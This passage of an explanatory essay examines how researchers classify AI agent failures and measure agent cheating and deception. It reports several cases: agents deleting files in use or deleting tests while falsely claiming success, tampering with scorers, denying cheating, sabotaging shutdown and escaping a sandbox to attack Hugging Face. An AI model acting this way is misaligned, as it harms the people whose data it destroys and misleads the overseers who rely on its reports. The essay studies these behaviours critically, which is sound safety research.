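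Even with all this, some incidents will have a complete input, working tools and a bad output. Investigators could then name only the model as the faulty component, which would put the encoded request and the insecure card form in the same category. They need a way to separate these cases. They could use categories built from agents' own traces, or the human labels if each one comes with the re-run that could show it to be wrong.

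## Failure categories drawn from the records of AI agents

Another way to avoid borrowing categories from human error is to start with no categories. Several teams have now read traces, the step-by-step records of what AI agents wrote and did, and grouped the failures that look alike. This method relies less on categories from human error, but people still choose the traces, decide which step went wrong and name the groups, and many of the words they use are borrowed from descriptions of people.

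### From traces to categories

Researchers run agents on a set of tasks and keep the failed runs. They read the trace of each run and mark where the run first went wrong, since the first error often causes later ones. Then they write a short label for each failure, merge labels that describe the same thing and split those that cover more than one. Finally, two or more annotators label the same traces separately to see whether they agree.

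The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of judgements on which two annotators agree, and p_e is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In *Annotrace*, Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues (2026) had two AI models label the same traces. The models agreed 91% of the time, with a kappa of 0.82, which implies that they would have agreed 50% of the time by chance.

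A high kappa shows that annotators apply the definitions consistently, but not that the definitions identify causes, since annotators who share definitions can agree on every label even if the definitions are wrong about causes.

### MAST

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) studied seven systems in which several AI agents work on a task together. Six expert annotators used about 150 traces to build MAST, a scheme of 14 failure modes in three groups. The shares below are as quoted in *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026).

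| Group | Share of failures | Failure modes |
|---|---|---|
| Specification and design | 42% | Disobeying the task; disobeying the assigned role; repeating steps; losing the conversation history; not knowing when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | 37% | Restarting the conversation; not asking for clarification; drifting off the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent; acting against one's stated reasoning |
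| Verification | 21% | Stopping too early; checking too little; checking wrongly |

An earlier version of the study, *Why Do Multiagent Systems Fail?*, listed 18 failure modes in four groups. Even the same team could classify the data in more than one way.

Cemri and colleagues report a kappa of 0.88, reached after three rounds on 15 traces in which annotators discussed disagreements and changed definitions. This is normal practice and makes the definitions clearer, but it also teaches the annotators to think alike. In *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026), for example, Shah, Morovati and colleagues sorted software projects by whether they were really AI agents. Two annotators' kappa rose from 0.32 to 0.83 after they settled their differences and refined the criteria.

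Anyone can check some of MAST's failure modes, such as repeating a step, against the record. "Withholding information" is harder to check. In a person it suggests secrecy or rivalry, but in software the message format may have had no place for the information. Cemri and colleagues also discuss failures between agents in terms of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know and want. *ToMAS* (2026) used MAST's traces to build a test of that ability. One system alone supplied 217 candidate traces, but filtering left only 39 clean test items in total. Many failures with a label from this group may therefore be weak evidence about whether one agent misjudged what another knew.

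Some of the human template is built into the systems themselves. Several imitate a software company and give agents jobs such as programmer or reviewer. A designer did assign these roles, so "disobeying the assigned role" is an accurate description regardless of how the model works inside.

The traces also limit which failures annotators can find. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) describes a search of 600 MAST traces for one kind of clash between agents that use the same data at the same time. The search found none. According to the paper, this is because MAST's traces record conversations and tool calls, while these clashes show up in records of shared data.

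A MAST label alone doesn't show why a run failed, because successful runs can receive one too. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) compared failed and successful runs of three models. The label "incorrect verification" best distinguished failed runs from successful ones. For Gemini 3 Flash, it appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones, but for GPT-OSS-120B the figures were 94% and 50%.

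### Aegis

Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Aegis*, looked for failures that changes to the agent's environment could prevent. They collected 142 failed traces, totalling 3,656 turns, from three OpenAI models working on airline bookings, shop orders, files, customer records and medical records. They divided each task into subtasks and labelled the first one that failed, ignoring mistakes the agent corrected on its own.

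They found six categories and proposed a change to the environment for five of them. The counts below add up their results for GPT-4.1 on the 150 tasks they had analysed.

| Failure | Change to the environment | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't find all the data it needs | Show what else is available nearby | 13 | 2 |
| Loses track of where it is | Confirm the location after every move | 3 | 1 |
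| Mishandles a tool's output | Return results already sorted or calculated | 14 | 6 |
| Breaks a rule, or wrongly thinks a rule forbids something | Have the tool check the rules and show what they allow | 4 | 4 |
| Doesn't follow the user's instructions | None | 7 | 11 |
| Runs out of turns or tokens | Carry out the likely next step in advance | 12 | 8 |

Failures fell from 53 to 32. Failures in the category with no repair increased, partly because agents that got past an earlier obstacle then failed at a later one. Across all three models, the success rate rose by 11.8 percentage points on the analysed tasks and by 7 points on tasks the team hadn't studied.

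This is better evidence for the categories than a kappa score, because the labels led to repairs and most of the matching failures became rarer. But the comparison is between the original environments and the repaired ones as a whole, so it can't show that each repair reduced the failures in its own category.

Song and colleagues also tested one explanation. Their agents sometimes failed at simple jobs such as averaging a list of times. When they gave the model only the list, it consistently got the average right, so it could do the arithmetic. They concluded that the other text in the prompt had distracted it. "Distracted" is as human a word as "forgetful", but the test would have counted against this explanation if the model had also failed with only the list.

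### When different teams find the same categories

Albayaydh and colleagues collected 27 papers on how agents fail, published between 2023 and 2026. The papers named more than sixty categories of error, which they merged into six clusters:

- wrong tools, or tools used with wrong inputs
- plans that break some of their constraints
- performance that declines over long tasks
- poor coordination between agents
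- unsafe actions, including obeying planted instructions
- benchmarks that don't measure what they appear to

They point out that teams with unrelated annotators arrived at overlapping categories, which they consider better evidence that the taxonomy is valid than agreement within any single team. They have a point, since separate teams mostly can't talk each other into agreement the way members of one team can.

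But separate teams still share a language that describes capable things as planning, reasoning and remembering, and they study similar software. Albayaydh and colleagues note that most agents run in a loop called ReAct, which alternates between a thought, an action and an observation, so the traces are already divided into parts with mental-sounding names. The teams also read one another's work; for example, Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, name MAST as one source of their categories.

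Convergence between teams is weak evidence that their categories match the real causes if a shared vocabulary alone would probably produce it. Suppose teams would converge with probability 0.9 if their categories matched the real causes, and 0.8 if they merely shared a vocabulary. Someone who was 50% confident in the categories should then become only about 53% confident after seeing the teams converge, since 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 0.53.

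The two sets of categories also overlap less than they seem to. Albayaydh and colleagues match MAST's three groups to their clusters on coordination and on benchmarks. But MAST's verification group is about agents that don't check their work properly, while the benchmark cluster is about researchers whose tests give misleading scores. Albayaydh and colleagues also split and merged their clusters until each one fitted a stage of the agent's "reasoning-to-action pipeline", so it isn't surprising that the result looks like stages of reasoning. They acknowledge that another team might have drawn the boundaries differently.

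### Evidence that would tell the explanations apart

The most practical way to test whether "poor planning" and "poor memory" are different causes of failure is to try a repair for each on both groups of failures. If the causes differ, a planning aid should help more with failures labeled "poor planning", and a saved record of earlier steps should help more with those labeled "poor memory". If each repair fixed 40% of both groups, the distinction would be useless for prevention, however well annotators agreed on it.

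Researchers could also test the labels by recording the model's internal activity at the failed step, training a simple program to tell the two labels apart from that activity, and trying the program on new kinds of task. They would need to control for obvious clues such as length, since "memory" failures probably come late in long traces. If the program still worked, that would suggest that the labels match a real difference in the model. But outsiders can't run this test on the OpenAI models in Aegis because they don't have access to the models' internals.

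An easier check is to vary the annotators' vocabulary. One group could label the traces with words like "forgot" and "misunderstood", while another uses only words for inputs, tools and outputs. If both groups put the same traces together, the grouping doesn't depend on the vocabulary, though the category names may.

### One failure under two schemes

Shah and colleagues began with software repairs instead of traces. They sampled 385 faults from 13,602 bug reports and code changes in 40 agent projects and sorted them into 34 types. They recorded the visible symptom and the root cause separately. The most common root cause, at 28%, was a data schema mismatch, in which one component produces data in a form that the next doesn't expect. Changes in outside software that the agent relied on were second, at 22%.

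A trace can mislead readers about the cause of a failure. In 24 cases, the symptom was odd behaviour by the agent, such as repeating its reasoning, breaking its role or losing track of a conversation. Half of these were caused by how the surrounding program tracked its own state. In another case, agents built with Microsoft's AutoGen kept running because of faulty termination code. Someone who read only the trace might have chosen MAST's label for an agent that doesn't know when to stop.

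Shah and colleagues then surveyed 145 people, mostly in industry, who work on such systems. Respondents rated the relevance of the fault types at 3.97 out of 5 on average, and 83.8% said the scheme covered the faults they had met. Developers therefore recognise the categories, but this doesn't confirm the cause behind each one. Some respondents said the scheme lacked errors of meaning and coordination between agents. This gap may exist because the data came from bug trackers, which mostly hold problems that a programmer could fix in code.

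The medical agent in Aegis shows how much the choice of scheme can matter. Its record tool returned only part of a patient's history by default, and the agent often treated that part as the whole. Suppose a doctor asks for a patient's highest potassium reading in the past year:

1. The agent looks up the patient's ID.
2. It requests the readings and receives 20 of the 60 on file.
3. It picks the highest of the 20.
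4. It reports this as the highest of the year.

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) uses a cognitive scheme that sorts errors under reasoning, planning and system execution. The root causes of Shah and colleagues form an engineering scheme.

| | Cognitive scheme | Engineering scheme |
|---|---|---|
| First failure | Step 3, where the agent takes a partial list as complete | Step 2, where the tool sends a partial list without making that clear |
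| Likely label | Misinterpreted tool output | Data schema mismatch |
| Repair it suggests | Tell the agent to make sure its data is complete, or add a second agent to check | Have the tool report how many records exist and how many it has sent |

Song and colleagues made the engineering repair, and GPT-4.1's failures to find the data fell from ten to zero on the analysed medical tasks. After the repair, four runs failed because the agent gathered more data and ran out of room, but total failures fell from 11 to 5. Running the medical agent cost about 30% more.

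That doesn't prove the cognitive label wrong, because the experiment didn't test the repair the label suggests, a reminder to check for missing records. The reminder might have worked as well. A fair comparison would run the same tasks with the reminder, with the record count, with both and with neither.

A human clerk who received 20 readings and no hint of the other 40 would probably make the same mistake, so comparing the agent with people needn't lead to blaming it. The engineering scheme could also miss this failure, since the tool worked as designed and a developer might never have filed a bug report.

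### Language models as annotators

Reading traces by hand is slow, so researchers have tried using language models instead. Cemri and colleagues' automated annotator reached a kappa of 0.77 with human labels when given examples in its prompt, and 0.58 without them. In the same year, Deshpande and colleagues found much worse results on TRAIL, a set of 148 traces in which people marked 841 errors. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11%. TRAIL is harder because the model has to identify each error's category and exact location, while a MAST annotator only has to detect whether a failure mode occurs somewhere in the trace.

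Later systems do better. Bi and colleagues convert a trace into a graph of steps and then ask a model a separate question about each type of failure. Their method scored up to 54%, compared with 18% for GPT-5.1 reading the trace on its own. But they built the test by inserting failures from their own list of categories into successful runs. A method could therefore get a perfect score by recognising those categories, even if they fitted natural failures badly. On traces from hand-built agent systems, the method found the failing step that people had marked only 22% to 34% of the time.

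Human labels are an imperfect standard. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) reports a kappa of only 0.40 among four experts looking for invented facts. An automated judge agreed better with the experts' majority vote (0.71) than the experts did with one another. For *MASIF* (2026), two people checked 45 traces that a model had labelled. Between them they found 21 failures the model had missed, but only five of these were found by both.

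These studies still rely on human categories. In most of them, people wrote the list given to the model. Huang and colleagues' tool has a model propose the first list, but that model learned to describe failures from human writing. The kappa of 0.82 between two models is weak evidence that the labels are correct, since models from different companies often make the same errors.

### What engineering labels cost

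Engineering labels are easier to check. Anyone with the log can confirm that the tool sent 20 of 60 readings, but not whether the agent "misinterpreted" them. Outside the medical tasks, Song and colleagues' repairs also generally made the agents cheaper to run.

But these labels, even MAST's broader ones, go out of date when the design changes. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines teams in which each agent keeps its own private record of the conversation. Three of MAST's failure modes don't arise in these teams, including the loss of conversation history, and some new failures have no counterpart in MAST. Narrower labels will go out of date faster. A regulator who counted failures from running out of tokens would see the number fall whenever developers raised the limit, even if agents were no safer.

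Technical category names also mean little to people outside the company. A hospital manager can't do much with "data schema mismatch". "The agent didn't check its data" is easier to understand, but it may lead the manager to fix the wrong thing.

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 public incidents by how the interaction between people and an agent broke down, with attention to what the people could know, see, stop and undo. When a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a founder's database in 2025, for instance, the founder found out only afterwards. All 12 categories appeared both when people took part in every step and when the agent worked mostly alone, so they may survive changes in design better than engineering labels do. The scheme still relies on prior assumptions, because Wang and colleagues built the categories within stages taken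 from older design guidelines.

These categories refer to people without assuming that the agent thinks like a person. An engineer couldn't tell from them what to fix, so an incident record would also need an engineering label. Someone would also have to find out what the user saw, which public incident reports often leave out. For the potassium reading, the record would show that the tool sent 20 of 60 results without making clear that there were more, and that the doctor couldn't have known from the agent's answer that 40 were missing.

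## Tests for deception and cheating

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that includes a measure of how often AI agents cheat. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. These rates describe what the agents did, but "cheat" is a word for human conduct, and many readers will take it to mean that the agents knowingly and intentionally did wrong.

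### What counts as cheating

For each of 20 models, the tracker gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios are set in 11 environments, and each variant runs five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). An agent counts as cheating if it tampers with the scorer, reaches a goal in a way that undermines that goal, or crosses a boundary it should not cross. In one case, an agent had to free up space in a build cache, a shared store of files that saves programmers from building the same software again. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

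The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance, but the order near the top is less certain. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. If a model ran each of the 25 scenarios five times, a score of 0.8% would mean it cheated once in 125 runs.

Other testers have defined cheating in ways that leave less to interpretation. In its tests of hacking skill, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) counts a model as cheating if it goes outside the scope of the task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. NIST, the US standards agency, has a category for agents that solve a task with information they wouldn't have had in the real situation. Both use AI tools to search the test records for cheating. AISI treats its figures as lower bounds, and NIST says its figures show what the tool detected and are not claims about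 any model. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) doesn't need a judge, because its tasks contain deliberate shortcuts and a program can detect when an agent takes one.

### What the word "cheat" adds

A student who cheats in an exam knows the rule and breaks it to gain something. The word "cheating" therefore presupposes that a person knew the rule and had a motive for breaking it, as does Reason's category of violations. The build-cache agent may have read that another team was using the file, or it may never have received that information, and the deletion would look the same in either case.

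Sometimes the record does contain evidence that a model knew its action was prohibited or its claim was false. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out. Zhang's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026) describes a programming agent that deleted a test it couldn't convert, then announced that it had converted the set. Its written reasoning mentioned the deletion, so missing information can't explain the false announcement.

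Asking the agent afterwards is less informative. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in AISI's tests cheated and most would not admit it when asked. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) shows why a model's later answer is weak evidence about its earlier state, even though a similar denial from a person would suggest guilt. Suppose someone asks a model to choose a secret number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE". Several questions later, the model says the number was 7. Rerunning only that last answer, with the earlier conversation unchanged, may produce a different number each time, so the model can't have settled on 7 beforehand. Similarly, a model's denial may be false without showing that it meant to hide anything when it broke the rule.

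The word also suggests a lasting trait, since many people expect someone who cheats in small matters to cheat in large ones. Cawley (2026) quotes this inference in the headline, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Some evidence supports it. Faisal mentions research by Anthropic in which models that learned to cheat in training later misbehaved more seriously, and Vaid found that agents exposed to a teammate's cheat often cheated again on a new problem. In both cases, though, the models had first been taught or shown how to cheat. These findings don't establish whether a model's rate on the tracker predicts what it would do with a company's accounts. Testing the same 20 models on both could answer that.

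### From naming a behaviour to explaining it

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that research on humanlike misbehaviour in AI needs stronger evidence. They divide a typical study into four stages, in which researchers name a behaviour, build a set of test cases, run an experiment, and then explain the cause. A mistake at any stage can lead researchers to conclude more than the evidence supports.

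Researchers use the same name for different things. "Deception" can mean a false statement, a false statement that benefits the speaker, or a plan to mislead someone. Gupta and colleagues want each study to define the behaviour in measurable terms and list what the definition excludes. One definition they suggest for deception is systematically producing outputs that make an evaluator less accurate about the facts. A thermometer that always reads two degrees too high would also meet that definition. Readers who see only the word "deception" will still assume more than the researchers measured.

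Test cases can fail to contain the behaviour they are meant to test. Gupta and colleagues checked DeceptionBench, a set of 150 scenarios, and found 27 in which at least one version of the prompt left out a fact the model needed. In one, a client asks for help presenting a certificate for a $50,000 donation to the tax authority. The prompt omits that the client never made the donation, but the judge scoring the answer has this information, so a helpful answer counts as deception. The benchmark's reported 97.1% agreement with human annotators did not reveal this problem. Each scenario has six versions, so the flaw could affect as few as 3% of the prompts, if only one version of each of the 27 was faulty.

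Gupta and colleagues studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave much more widely. Models trained to write insecure code are the best-known case. Researchers usually have another model score the answers from 0 to 100 for how well they fit human values, and count those below 30 as misaligned. For one model trained on legal material, the misalignment rate was 27% if a score of exactly 30 didn't count as misaligned and 42% if it did. The rate was 33% either way when each answer's score was the average of the scores the scoring model might have given, weighted by their probabilities.

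They also trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, on 5,000 harmless examples of unpopular tastes in areas such as art and music. Afterwards 5.9% of its coherent answers counted as misaligned, compared with 4.0% in an earlier study that had used malicious code. So a rate of a few per cent after malicious training doesn't show that the malice caused it. The 5.9% is itself uncertain, because it came from answers to only eight questions and ranged from 3.7% to 12.9% with different judges and cut-offs. The original insecure-code research also had a better control, in which the user asked for the insecure code. The effect then went away, which is hard to explain if any unusual training can cause it.

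Gupta and colleagues think researchers make the biggest leaps when they explain what causes a behaviour. Some researchers try to detect deception with probes, simple programs trained to recognise a pattern in a model's internal activity. Gupta and colleagues tested two published probes on honest text that resembled deception. When the model was being sarcastic, playing a game of giving wrong answers, or reciting an actor's line, the probes flagged deception 87% to 100% of the time. They did much better on translated or paraphrased lies, with false alarms below 36%. So the probes were responding to something that often accompanies lying, such as falsehood or role-play, rather than to an intention to mislead. Gupta and colleagues note that other probes might do better.

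To support a causal claim, researchers should change the suspected cause, show that the behaviour changes as predicted, and check that related behaviours change less. They should also test ordinary explanations first. For example, some models sabotaged attempts to shut them down, apparently to preserve themselves. A later investigation traced much of this behaviour to ambiguous instructions and the models' incentive to finish the task.

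The amount of evidence they want depends on the claim. Sycophancy shows how this works:

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What it can justify |
|---|---|---|
| The model agrees with users' false beliefs in a certain share of test conversations | A defined test and a reliable scorer | Monitoring, disclosure and further study |
| Talking to the model leaves users with more false beliefs | Measurements of real people in realistic use | Limits on deployment, or regulation |
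| A particular training reward causes the agreement | An experiment that changes the reward and little else | A safety argument that must hold in new conditions |

The claim that the model "wants to please" belongs in the last row, but researchers often have evidence only for the first. A study can establish a narrow cause without measuring any harm to users, so researchers don't have to work through the rows in order.

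### Inferring a mind from behaviour

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare research on AI scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that developers didn't intend, to 1970s attempts to teach apes language. They find that the ape researchers credited the animals with too many human traits, relied too much on anecdotes and description, and lacked a strong theory of what they were testing.

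A chimpanzee that signs "water" and "bird" beside a swan may have invented a name for the swan, or it may have named two things it could see. One striking episode can't settle which. Researchers would have to record all the animal's signs and know in advance which pattern each explanation predicts. A single transcript in which a model appears to scheme has the same weakness, but AI researchers can rerun the situation with one detail changed.

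Some scientists recommend a stricter rule to guard against anthropomorphic bias, which Rushing (2024), in *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, expresses in terms of probability. According to the rule, behaviour is no evidence of a cognitive ability unless some theoretical feature justifies the inference. If C is the ability, B the behaviour and T the feature, then

P(C | B, not T) = P(C | not T)

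For deception, T might be an internal representation of what the other person believes. If the model lacks this representation, its misleading answers should not change a tester's confidence that it can deceive.

The rule matters less when the tester is unsure about T. Suppose a tester thinks there is an even chance that the feature is present and, separately, an even chance that the model has the ability. With the feature, the behaviour appears 90% of the time if the model has the ability and 30% if it doesn't. Without the feature, it appears 60% of the time either way. After seeing the behaviour, a tester who was certain the feature was present would be 75% confident in the ability, and one who was certain it was absent would stay at 50%. The unsure tester should be 62.5% confident. Under this rule, a behavioural test is worthless only to someone who is certain the feature is absent, and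 few people can claim that certainty about current models.

Shkolnikov proposes a test that separates some of the possibilities. A program could flip one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it would trade and not admit it, which looks like deceit, though nothing in the program favours misleading anyone. To rule out this kind of explanation, researchers can compare how often a model denies a trade it made, which protects the gains, with how often it admits to one it didn't make, which gains nothing. A model that does both equally often is just inaccurate, but if it mainly denies real trades, the benefit of misleading someone probably influences its answers.

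In experiments on two families of open models, Shkolnikov found that deceptive-looking behaviour sometimes occurred without the supposed mechanism. In other cases, what the recipient knew did affect the model's preference for a misleading answer. Even that effect doesn't show that the model came up with the strategy itself, since the strategy could have come from the prompt or the training text.

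### The case for keeping human labels

The best reason to keep words like "belief" and "goal" is that they help people predict what a model will do. *Trilemma* (2026) studies how agents choose between honesty, confidentiality and finishing a task. It defends using such words by arguing that a reader who attributes a goal to the agent after the first half of a run can predict the second half far better than one who doesn't. It makes no claim about mental states and acknowledges that it is often hard to tell whether an agent acted intentionally.

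Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested this kind of prediction. They asked models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three fields: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability, while others asked for a decision or offered a bet. Smolin and Wilder assumed that a single number z, the model's degree of belief, lay behind all 16 answers about a case. For yes-or-no decisions, they used

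log odds of "yes" = a + b · (log odds of z)

where a and b depend on the question. They estimated z from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order roughly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Predictions also carried over to new kinds of question and new fields. Weaker models were much less consistent.

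That is good evidence for using "belief" with capable models, at least about simple facts. It could also let a tester measure the knowledge part of "cheat" by estimating what a model believes from its other answers and comparing that with what it tells a user. But Smolin and Wilder didn't test intent, and a model can have a stable belief about a patient's kidneys without a stable disposition to mislead.

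Another reply is that harm needs a response whatever caused it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face had to deal with the intrusion whether or not the agents intended it. This is a good reason to act quickly and an equally good one to leave intent out of the first report. Gupta and colleagues accept that behavioural evidence can justify precautions, and that calls for more evidence have delayed action on dangers such as tobacco, but they object to describing uncertain evidence as settled.

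Stricter standards could also lead researchers to add several judges and hundreds of hand-scored answers to an appendix just because reviewers expect them, even when reading the transcripts has already shown that the judge works well enough. How much checking is worthwhile depends on the claim. A judge that can only place the rate somewhere between 4% and 13% may be adequate for a first paper showing that a large effect exists, but it can't show that a new training method reduces the rate by a tenth. Later studies often reuse the questions and judge from the first one, as Gupta and colleagues did with their eight questions, so a shortcut that was reasonable at first can end up supporting claims that need more careful measurement.

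### One deletion described twice

The build-cache case can be described in terms of intent or in terms of conditions and outputs:

| | Intent | Conditions and outputs |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | The agent knew the file was in use, deleted it to meet its target and kept quiet about it | With an instruction to free space and permission to delete shared files, the agent deleted a file in use and filed no report |
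| Prediction | It will mislead people in other jobs when that helps it succeed | It will do the same in similar clean-up jobs |
| Safeguards | Train it to be honest, and check its reports on all its work | Block the deletion of files in use, and have the software log every deletion |

The second description needs less evidence, because an engineer can confirm it from the log and estimate how often the behavior occurs by repeating the run. It also leads to experiments that vary the conditions. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on a set of hacking tasks with increasingly strict instructions against cheating, and the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. A developer can use that result without deciding whether the models became more honest.

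The intent description contains claims that the log may not support, but the engineer can test most of them. The engineer could run the task with and without a clear notice that another team is using the file. If the agent deletes the file only when the notice is missing, it lacked information, and honesty training would be the wrong fix. The engineer could also compare what the agent reports after harmless and harmful deletions. If it reports 90% of the harmless ones but 20% of the harmful ones, it is selectively leaving out bad news, whereas if it reports 20% of both, it seldom reports deletions of any kind.

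Dropping the intent description altogether would lose the prediction about other jobs. A lock on the build cache does nothing about an agent that prepares a company's accounts, and a developer who thinks only about caches and permissions has no reason to check those accounts. Someone who suspects dishonesty does have a reason, and checking a sample takes only an afternoon, which is little to lose if the accounts turn out to be accurate. The lock protects the other team's files whether the agent was dishonest or just uninformed, so the engineer can install it before running any of these tests.
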